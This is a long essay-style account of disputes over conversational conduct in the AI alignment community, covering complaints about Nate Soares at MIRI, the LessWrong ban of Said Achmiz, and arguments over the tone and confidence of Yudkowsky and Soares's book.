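Turner described a 90-minute conversation about alignment that he had with Soares in July 2022. He said it "killed my excitement for engaging with the MIRI-sphere" and punctured his excitement for alignment theory. According to Turner's notes, Soares kept saying he had not yet ruled out some unflattering explanation of Turner's reasoning. Turner had admired Soares, which made it worse, and he said he would give up 10% of his liquid assets to erase the conversation and its effects. In the first half, he tried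 to cooperate and felt steamrolled. In the second half, he treated the conversation as a fight, attacked claims he thought were shaky, and found that he and Soares were about even.

Soares did not dispute the description. He said an onlooker would have seen him flustered and frustrated, raising his voice and "being mean in various of his replies". He had told Turner soon afterwards that he regretted his behaviour and not having warned him.

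By Turner's account, he lost interest in a kind of work because of how a senior person treated him, but he kept criticising MIRI's views in public, including in LessWrong's feedback thread two months later. He objected to Soares's behaviour on practical grounds, saying that people who want to persuade others should not punish them for talking. He said he would have been more open to Soares's views if the conversation had gone better.

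The other complaint, about conduct in MIRI's office, came from Kurt Brown, who posts as KurtB and worked there as a contractor from September 2017 to June 2018. He called Soares "mean and scary" towards office staff and described angry outbursts over small things, such as the kitchen running out of bread or a choice of restaurant. In the most discussed incident, Brown had taken on the job of pumping up Soares's bicycle tyres and had trouble with the pump. When Brown tried to raise the problem after a tyre went flat on the road, Soares snapped "Learn!" and left the room. Brown eventually quit, partly because of Soares's behaviour.

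Soares replied that the accounts sounded accurate, and apologised. He offered some context but said it did not excuse the experience. By his account, the office staff had been asking people for little jobs to do, and had several times missed deadlines they had given him. He had just walked the rest of his commute after the flat tyre, and took Brown's remark as an indirect way of asking to be excused. He said that gently sending Brown to his manager would have been closer to his own standards, but doubted that people with his emotional makeup could always manage this. He added that people described him as almost yelling if he stayed and spoke while frustrated, and as storming out if he left.

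Brown did not accept that Soares had been trapped. He said a few extra words before leaving would have been enough, or an apology when the two stood in silence in a lift soon afterwards. He also worried that Soares's calm, kind comments would mislead readers about how Soares had behaved at MIRI. After about six years, the two remembered some details differently, including who dealt with the damaged tyre.

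Brown had kept all this to himself for more than five years because he did not want the trouble, doubted that anybody would listen, and feared interfering with work that might save the world. He decided to speak after Turner complained publicly that people were failing to hold Soares to ordinary standards. Similarly, a student had published his objections to Yudkowsky in June 2022 after Christiano published his own. But Brown had been withholding a complaint about a powerful person's conduct, so his silence is not evidence that critics were withholding arguments about AI.

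Other people had better experiences with Soares. Gillen found his style unusually easy to get on with and considered him about as respectful as Kwa. Turner himself noted that a fair number of the current and former MIRI employees he had talked to had got on basically fine with Soares. Barnett said that conversations with him about anything other than alignment were often fun and kind.

### Why the warnings did not arrive

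After their 2022 conversation, Soares had written to Turner that anyone who asked to discuss their alignment ideas should obviously get Soares's warnings about working with him. Turner took this as a promise and was angry to learn that most of Kwa's team had received no warning. Soares said he had meant that this was a sensible thing to try from then on, and that he had not meant to take on a solemn duty.

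At that time, Soares's warnings were a list of his own flaws, which he used as a reminder when he told people why they might dislike working with him. He remembered going through it with Hebbar on a long walk. Hebbar only faintly remembered this, which Turner thought showed that the warning had been too weak. Soares had not warned the people Hebbar hired. He regarded them as Hebbar's employees, had not planned to work with them directly, and assumed that Hebbar would tell them what to expect. They first joined an occasional call, then more of them, and after some months he was giving feedback on everyone's work, without any clear moment that would have reminded him to warn them. In retrospect, he called it silly that he had never checked.

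Soares later expanded the list into a written communication handbook. Its section on his failure modes has twelve headings, including "Lashing out", "Condescension", "Dismissal" and "Retaliation". Kwa heard about the draft from a friend of Soares's in November 2022, and the team received a version after asking for advice on how to talk to Soares. One commenter praised the handbook as ten times the effort that most difficult people would make. Another suspected that only someone as senior as Soares could write a guide to his behaviour instead of having to change it.

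The handbook seems to have helped very little. It offered readers other ways to hold a conversation, but Soares said nobody on the team ever asked to use one. He had more success when he noticed a discussion getting heated and offered to lie on the floor in a funny hat. The next two people MIRI hired had both read the handbook, and he still had difficulties with one of them.

Soares thought he had corrected the fault that Turner complained of. He had been frustrated with Turner, whereas with Hebbar's team he felt despair, and he did not recall losing his temper with any of them. Kwa's description of him becoming distressed and sad fits this, but it also suggests that controlling his anger did not make it much easier for people to disagree with him.

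### Warn people, change the behaviour or hold the employer responsible

Brown and Turner mainly wanted people to be warned in advance about what they might face. Brown said he was not asking Soares to change his personality and would have been content if MIRI had warned him before he took the job, because he would have turned it down. Turner argued that with good warnings, people like Hebbar and Gillen could work with Soares and people he would hurt could stay away.

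Soares doubted that warnings would do this. He did not believe that two people at a whiteboard who asked for his opinion as he walked past would withdraw the question if he warned them that he might get frustrated. Barnett's experience partly supports him. Barnett would have liked a warning, but doubted that it would have changed anyone's decision to join, and thought that people cannot easily tell how unpleasant such conversations are until they are having them. A warning may still help people prepare or blame themselves less, but it does not address the objections they keep to themselves once they have joined.

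One commenter objected to any norms that protect people from hurt feelings, fearing that people would learn to take offence, sincerely, at views they wanted to suppress. The commenter argued that if blunt people must warn that they may hurt somebody, gentle people should have to warn that their complaints about tone may silence somebody. This worry is reasonable for public debate, where anyone can join in and complaints about manner can crowd out the subject, as they did under Kwa's dialogue, but it is much less convincing in the case of a contractor who wanted to explain a problem with a bicycle pump.

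Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who had managed many researchers, wanted the behaviour to change. He said that he knew little about MIRI from the inside, but that the accounts described conduct far outside anything he would accept. He did not believe that Soares was incapable of changing, because he had seen other people say the same of themselves and then improve once their outbursts had consequences for them. He suggested that any staff member Soares yelled at should stop doing office work for him until he apologised and credibly committed to doing better. Someone asked whether anybody had said that Soares yelled at them, and Brown had written that Soares did not exactly yell. Steinhardt also wrote that leaders whom people are afraid to cross are less likely to hear what they need to know. Kwa had reported that people held things back from Soares, though they did so to avoid making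 him despair.

Soares accepted that he had room to improve and said he had worked at it for years with partial success. But he denied breaking the community's norms. He thought people now follow many different rules of conversation, and that each party in these cases had violated rules the other considered basic. He also thought that, as the senior person, he bore more responsibility for making things go well. Turner called this "preposterous". He said that asking Soares for ordinary courtesy started a long negotiation about norms, which continued until the other person gave up.

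Several commenters thought that arguing about Soares's character let MIRI off too lightly. One held that anyone who employs a difficult person must check that new colleagues have been warned. Another blamed most of the trouble on poor management. Brown had reported to a manager who could have dealt with the pump, and the mentor for Hebbar's hires had never agreed to the role. Making the employer responsible has the advantage of not relying on a person to notice his own faults while losing his temper.

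Another commenter disagreed that Soares communicates badly. "I think Nate is incorrect about important things," they wrote, arguing that wrong ideas tend to look badly explained and that Soares explained his sensible ideas well. They considered it more respectful to criticize his ideas than his communication. They also feared that if everyone blamed his personality, MIRI would replace him with someone gentler who kept the same beliefs and secrecy.

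This argument has some merit. A false claim is hard to explain convincingly, and listeners who can't follow the explanation may wrongly blame the speaker's manner or their own ability. If Soares was wrong about AI, that would also explain why Barnett found him easy to talk to on other subjects, although despair about alignment would explain it equally well. But Barnett found the conversations painful even though he thought Soares's picture of the problem was important and might be right. A mistake about AI also wouldn't explain the incidents in the office. The commenter's stronger point is that a complaint about manner can replace an argument about substance. Kwa had wanted to discuss whether MIRI's secrecy slowed research down, but most of the people who answered him discussed Soares's temper.

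MIRI later adopted something close to the employer's remedy. Lisa Thiergart, its new research manager, announced in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* that Soares no longer directly managed anyone and that new researchers would report to her by default. Anyone who wanted to work under him would first read accounts like those in the thread, talk to people who had worked with him, and have a trial period with support if things went wrong. She said that his exceptional skills did not excuse his behaviour and that he cared deeply about his colleagues. These rules would have helped Brown and probably Kwa, but they would not have covered Turner, who had only gone to Soares to talk about alignment.

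## 2024 to 2026: departures, moderation and the quarrel over a book's tone

### Turner moves to his own website

In November 2024 Turner, who had criticised MIRI's views on LessWrong for years, moved his writing to his own website. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* (2024), he told LessWrong readers that he would still copy new posts to the forum but, with a few exceptions, would not read or answer comments there. He had already transferred all 120 of his LessWrong posts to the new site, where he did not plan to allow comments, and he invited people to email him instead.

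Turner wrote that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong because the site and parts of its community fell short of his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He put off most of the details because he wanted the announcement to be happy. His list covers both how people treat each other and how well they reason, so it doesn't show how much the site's tone influenced his decision. The only criticism he described at any length was that people in AI alignment relied on loose analogies, such as the one between training an AI and evolution producing the human genome, without naming a mechanism that the two share. He offered $50 to anyone who found such an analogy in what he had written since July 2022.

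He had been unhappy for some time. Eleven months earlier, in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, he wrote that he slightly dreaded logging on and saw a lot of groupthink in the community, although he thought this had improved. His painful conversation with Soares took place even before that.

Turner kept publishing after he left, and launched the site with a new essay on whether AI might seek power for its own sake. He did give up the back-and-forth with readers. A pessimist who finds a mistake in one of his posts can still point it out in a comment on the LessWrong copy, but Turner will probably not read it.

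In 2025 Turner returned to LessWrong to describe the risks of complaining about powerful people. He had spoken to about ten people about their experiences. He said that people could lose jobs, invitations and funding for speaking out, and that junior researchers might worry about moderators holding back their work on the Alignment Forum. He also thought LessWrong readers expected people to describe painful experiences calmly and treated any sign of distress as irrational. He gave no example there of a moderator punishing anyone. He was talking about complaints of bad conduct, not technical objections, but a junior researcher who believes him has a reason to avoid both.

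### The ban on Said Achmiz

LessWrong's moderators were also worried about losing authors. On 22 August 2025 Habryka, the head moderator, banned the commenter Said Achmiz for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). His central charge was that a harsh critic can stop other people from posting. The dispute was not mainly about AI, but commenters had made the same complaint about Yudkowsky.

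Habryka often asked users what they thought of LessWrong's culture. More than half the time, they either praised the site for forcing people to get their arguments together or said that posting was unrewarding because commenters would seize on something minor and sneer. When he asked how they had formed these impressions, he often learned that a comment by Achmiz had played a large part. Habryka thought both descriptions were right.

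He then explained how a typical thread went wrong. Achmiz would ask an innocent-looking question or hint that the author had done something improper. The author would write a long answer, and Achmiz would dismiss it. If someone asked what standard he was applying, he would say he was only discussing the subject, not judging anyone. The author would eventually give up, feel that a lot of people on LessWrong hated them, and probably not post again.

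Habryka guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. On that estimate, a critic who spends ten minutes on each of six questions has used an hour, while the author needs five. The critic can also disappear at any point without anyone minding, whereas readers may take an author's silence as an admission. Few people vote that deep in a thread, so a handful of very active users can make it look as if the whole site is against the author. (Habryka said he had not looked at the voting data and was not confident about this part.)

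He also borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. A penalty deters an offence only if the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught is greater than the offender's gain. An offence worth 10 needs a penalty above 20 if moderators catch it half the time, and above 100 if they catch it one time in ten. Veiled hostility is hard to prove, so Habryka wanted to punish it more severely than open hostility. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that moderators punish only the guilty. They are most likely to misjudge remarks when hostility is hardest to prove, and a heavier penalty makes each mistake worse.

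Habryka also feared the opposite failure, a site like LinkedIn where people protect each other's reputations and nobody says anything critical. He credited Achmiz with helping to prevent that. He said he had spent around a hundred hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented, and had been more patient because Achmiz had built useful websites for the community.

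### Davis's defence of graceless critics

Zack Davis, a regular LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, had defended this kind of critic two years before the ban. In *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* (2023), he argued that politeness is largely a way of hiding information. He reasoned that more information can never leave an ideal reasoner worse off, so people who try to reason that way will sometimes be rude. His real-life example was Richard Feynman, who as a junior physicist on the Manhattan Project told Niels Bohr bluntly which of his ideas would not work. Bohr had sought Feynman out because the other physicists were too in awe of him to disagree.

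The story about Feynman and Bohr is a good argument for letting unknown researchers be blunt with Yudkowsky. It is a weaker argument for letting Yudkowsky be blunt with them, because Feynman's opinion of Bohr could not harm Bohr.

One commenter answered that irritated people become more resistant to whatever the rude person believes. A later reviewer pointed out that Feynman's bluntness had improved Bohr's thinking rather than Feynman's. *Lack of Social Grace Is a Lack of Skill* (2025) describes how its author once asked somebody why they cared about "something boring like horses" and learned no more than a polite question would have revealed. Davis's premise also applies only to criticism that a person has already received, and does not cover an author who stops writing to avoid more criticism.

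Davis responded to the ban in May 2026, in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. He argued that a forum can force people to make sound arguments only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including things the author thinks unimportant. He also noted that the unhappy users Habryka described did not say their critics were mistaken.

Davis also re-examined Habryka's main example, a 2018 comment thread on a post in which Benjamin Hoffman used yeast to show what a good explanation looks like. Achmiz had quoted two passages from the post and added only "Hm." Habryka read this as a veiled accusation, while Davis read it as a point about teaching, because Hoffman had criticised schools for not teaching practical skills and then taken his examples of such skills from adventure stories. When Achmiz later disputed that the post would enable anyone to make good cider, Habryka counted this as another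 insinuation and did not discuss whether Achmiz was right.

Davis was right that this should matter, since an author can't fairly complain about a correct objection. But "Hm." also left Hoffman to work out what the objection was, and Habryka had complained about this unequal effort. Hoffman later called Achmiz insulting and said that his demands for rigour did not seem sensibly prioritised.

Davis found Habryka's preference for open hostility hard to believe. In July 2025, Davis had written that moderators were pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", and Habryka had warned him that such language would get him banned on other threads. A moderator can forbid both open and veiled hostility and still consider the veiled kind worse. But a critic who is told to express contempt openly, and is then warned for doing so, may reasonably decide to say nothing.

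### Had Achmiz driven authors away?

Habryka had written that many top authors gave Achmiz as a leading reason for not wanting to post or comment. In June 2025 he named Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand and himself as examples, and said there were dozens more. Davis checked two of the names. Alexander told Davis he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience with him. Habryka replied that Achmiz had come up when he and Alexander discussed the site in about 2019. Alexander said he did not remember this but trusted Habryka.

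Falkovich had written in 2018 that he used to find Achmiz disagreeable, but that his feelings "flipped entirely to become positive" once Achmiz said he was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka called this case complicated and said that he and Falkovich had also talked about it. Falkovich's reaction suggests that much of the hurt came from what he thought lay behind the comments, since Achmiz's style had not changed but Falkovich no longer took it as a sign of hatred.

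Davis did find five authors who had complained publicly. Sabien had kept a post off LessWrong because of Achmiz, van Nostrand thought it would be good if Achmiz left, and Trinley Goldenberg thanked the moderators for the ban. The other two disliked Achmiz's comments but did not ask for him to be removed from the whole site, and one, Lucas Gloor, later said he had come to like several of them. Davis concluded that only Sabien clearly fit Habryka's claim. Sabien had been in a long public conflict with Achmiz, and in 2023 a moderator wrote that both men were probably among the five users who drew the most complaints.

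Davis checked a claim about silenced authors against what those authors had said and found it considerably overstated. But his method favoured that result, because he could check only people whom Habryka had named or who had complained in public. A newcomer who posts once, gets a comment like "Hm." and never comes back is in neither group. Habryka also said that he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen the effects himself. Davis answered that authors should have complained if Achmiz really threatened the site, so a lack of complaints would be evidence that he didn't. That argument works for established authors but is much weaker for newcomers who left before anyone knew their names.

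Davis thought authors who disliked Achmiz should ban him from their own posts, as eight users had done. Habryka thought this did not work, because Achmiz would publicly question the motives of authors who banned him. Such bans also have the disadvantage of letting the person under criticism choose the critics. In 2025 Soares blocked Turner, who called it retaliation for sharing unfavourable information. Another participant said that Turner had been more or less "hounding" Soares and suggested a private motive. Turner denied this and pointed out that he had said nothing in public about Soares's conduct between November 2023 and June 2025.

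A moderator who bans someone from the whole site at least has to defend the decision to everyone. But Habryka had listed himself among the discouraged authors, so he was both judge and complainant. He had considered appointing independent judges but decided that good ones would be hard to find and that committees rarely try hard. He told users they could get him removed by persuading the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation he runs. They could also persuade Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong sixteen years earlier, to give the job to someone else.

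The ban also seems to have driven at least one user away. Habryka had asked anyone who gave up on LessWrong to say so loudly instead of quietly fading, and this user appears to have done so in the comments on *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. They called the decision a critical step backwards and said they had disagreed with the moderators before, but that this time "will be the last".

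### A calmer book by Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book is for the general public, but many of its reviewers already shared the authors' concern, and several of them judged its tone separately from its arguments.

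In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that he often found Yudkowsky and Soares's writing about AI annoying but had enjoyed listening to this book. He called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic danger for general readers, though he thought the last part was pretty bad. Even so, the book did not persuade him of its thesis, because it did not address counterarguments he considered crucial. He recommended it anyway.

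Other sympathetic readers enjoyed it less. *Book Review* (2025), from the AI news outlet Transformer, called the book "such a chore to read" while agreeing that it should be a wake-up call. Scott Alexander recommended it to general readers, although he was less certain of its main claim and thought its story of an AI takeover sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". These complaints are about prose and storytelling, not condescension.

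In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI, objected to the authors' attitude. She found the book only "marginally less condescending" than their earlier writing and said its subtext was that Yudkowsky considers most other AI safety researchers idiots. She also thought the authors visibly resented having to answer objections to a point they regard as obvious.

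But most of Collier's review is about the book's argument. The book repeats Yudkowsky's claim from 2022 that humanity gets only one real attempt at alignment. Collier argued that this holds only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it. By her count, the book gives this leap two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, said his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier disagreed.

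Collier also noticed that the book treats it as evidence of danger that developers "grow" AI systems through training instead of designing them by hand. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design them. Collier took this as a sign that the thesis was "selectively permeable to evidence". A new premise can legitimately lead to an old conclusion, but if AI is equally dangerous however people build it, the fact that they now grow it adds little support.

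The replies were also mostly about the argument. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) expressed disappointment with her review but welcomed people criticising the book and fighting over technical details. Collier answered in the comments that even if she agreed with all the book's conclusions, she would not think it made a strong case for them. She suspected that the real disagreement was over whether gradual progress would give people more than one attempt, much as Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed in 2022. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, the pessimists' own institute, disputed a review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog but praised it as smart and clearly in good faith, and said that he had laughed several times.

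Misreadings still occurred. A commenter on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apparently the philosopher William MacAskill, objected that the reply misstated his views in several places. In 2021, Yudkowsky had often made the same complaint about moderates.

### Is a confident title a fault of manner?

Readers also argued about the certainty of the title. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) defended it against people who thought Yudkowsky and Soares had broken a norm of honest discussion. He said they plainly believed the title, so they were not exaggerating, and he saw no obvious errors in how they had reached that belief. Their online material compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save them. Raemon himself was only about 60% sure that everyone would die if somebody built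 such an AI, and about 80% sure of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, agreed that the authors had done nothing seriously wrong but thought them unreasonably overconfident. He thought they were defending a probability above 98%, when a probability above 20% would be much easier to defend and would justify many of the same actions. In log odds, 98% is about 5.6 bits and 20% is −2 bits, so the stronger claim needs 7.6 more bits of evidence. Nanda expected thoughtful readers to notice the gap and reject the message.

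Raemon replied that Nanda was responding to "vibes-of-confidence" and should say which step of the argument was wrong. Nanda answered that he was not objecting to any single step. He thought many of the arguments might be true or might be false, and that nobody could be 98% sure of something so complicated with so little data. This can sound like a complaint about tone, but it is a proper objection to the substance and would apply however courteously the argument was made.

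Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of the book's main argument, thought Raemon was defending a narrower claim than the authors had made. Raemon had stressed that the title covers only AI built with something like present understanding. Greenblatt expected that before anyone built a superintelligence, people would have used enormous amounts of work by weaker AIs, and that this work might greatly improve that understanding. He thought the authors meant their warning to cover this case too. Vaniver found it "wild" to take comfort from the future being different. Raemon admitted that his phrasing had been somewhat slippery and decided to mention the disagreement earlier in his post.

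Raemon also criticised Yudkowsky's manner in live conversation and comment threads, though not in the book. He wrote that Yudkowsky often speaks "with a tone of 'I'm talking to idiots'" and does not visibly listen to careful arguments. He thought it a very valid complaint that Yudkowsky tends to talk down to his more thoughtful critics and reduce their positions to the nearest weak version. Raemon made these criticisms even though he shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism and was arguing on his behalf. He still did not want Yudkowsky to soften the message. As far as he could tell, Yudkowsky and Soares had toned themselves down for about eight years because people told them they were bad at public relations, and from their point of view this had gone badly.

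### Whether sympathisers should hold back

Raemon ended by asking people to disagree where appropriate, but not to give the book a hard time over pedantic points or "awkwardly distance" themselves from it because it did not exactly match what they would have said. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought it important that nobody feel pressured to keep quiet if they found the title unreasonable. He had in mind appeals to loyalty rather than condescension, and such appeals could keep a moderate silent even if every pessimist were polite.

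*This is a review of the reviews* (2025) led to a similar dispute. One person wanted people who are good at finding the truth to act like soldiers from time to time, and asked whether those with small objections were at least promoting the book. Someone with such objections replied that they had recommended it to acquaintances and would have praised it without nitpicking if they had a public platform. They kept their objections for places like LessWrong.

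Drake Thomas, another commenter on *The title is reasonable*, also adjusted his arguments to his audience. On LessWrong he argued against the pessimists, because he assumed everyone there knew AI was dangerous. Among people who just thought AI was cool, he argued that it was insanely dangerous. If many moderates do the same, LessWrong threads make them look further from the pessimists than they are.

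### "I'd just stop talking instead"

Late in 2025, MIRI was raising money and had turned from research to communication. Somebody wondering whether to support it wrote *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments* (2025). They loved Yudkowsky's writing but could not see how his insults helped. When they recommended the book, they found that opinions of Yudkowsky affected people's willingness to read it. They gave no numbers, but this is a firsthand report that his reputation lost him readers.

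As an example, the questioner recalled Yudkowsky saying that some effective altruists had the intelligence of a houseplant. Yudkowsky corrected the quotation. He had been asked whether people deserved credit for predicting in 2025 that advanced AI would arrive within 30 years, and had answered that this showed only more intelligence than a potted plant. He suggested that the questioner ask a language model to explain the difference. The questioner apologised for the misquotation, but noted that the original remark had a score of −43 and said that the suggestion about the language model was insulting too.

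Yudkowsky said, as he had in 2022, that politeness had not worked, and added that being less polite at least took less time. MIRI's main plan was for other people to talk to audiences who disliked his style. He said he was too tired to be a polite version of himself: "I'd just stop talking instead." When another commenter urged him to try to be less abrasive, he answered that he had tried when he was younger and less tired, and saw no reason to expect better "on the 13th try".

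By his account, a demand for courtesy could itself silence someone, but courtesy did not always require silence. One commenter said that nearly all of Yudkowsky's public writing that year was in the book and its appendices, where the commenter had not found him snapping at anyone. He could evidently be polite in a long project, perhaps with help from Soares and others. He found it harder in quick replies, where other researchers mostly encountered him.

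The commenters disagreed about how unusual Yudkowsky was. One said that almost everybody who argues online for long enough ends up snapping at people, and named Shlegeris among others. A commenter who was apparently Shlegeris disputed this after rereading about a hundred of his own recent comments. He judged that Yudkowsky's typical LessWrong comment over the past year was about as abrasive as the worst 2% of his own. Another participant thought Yudkowsky stood out because he insulted his allies, meaning effective altruists, who had paid for much of the work on AI safety. Someone replied that Yudkowsky did not regard effective altruists as allies.

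The questioner was partly persuaded. They had recently come to think his stronger warnings were probably right, because enough other people said the warnings had helped them. They still did not understand why he sometimes took extra time to raise his own status or lower someone else's, but they told him they would rather he kept talking.
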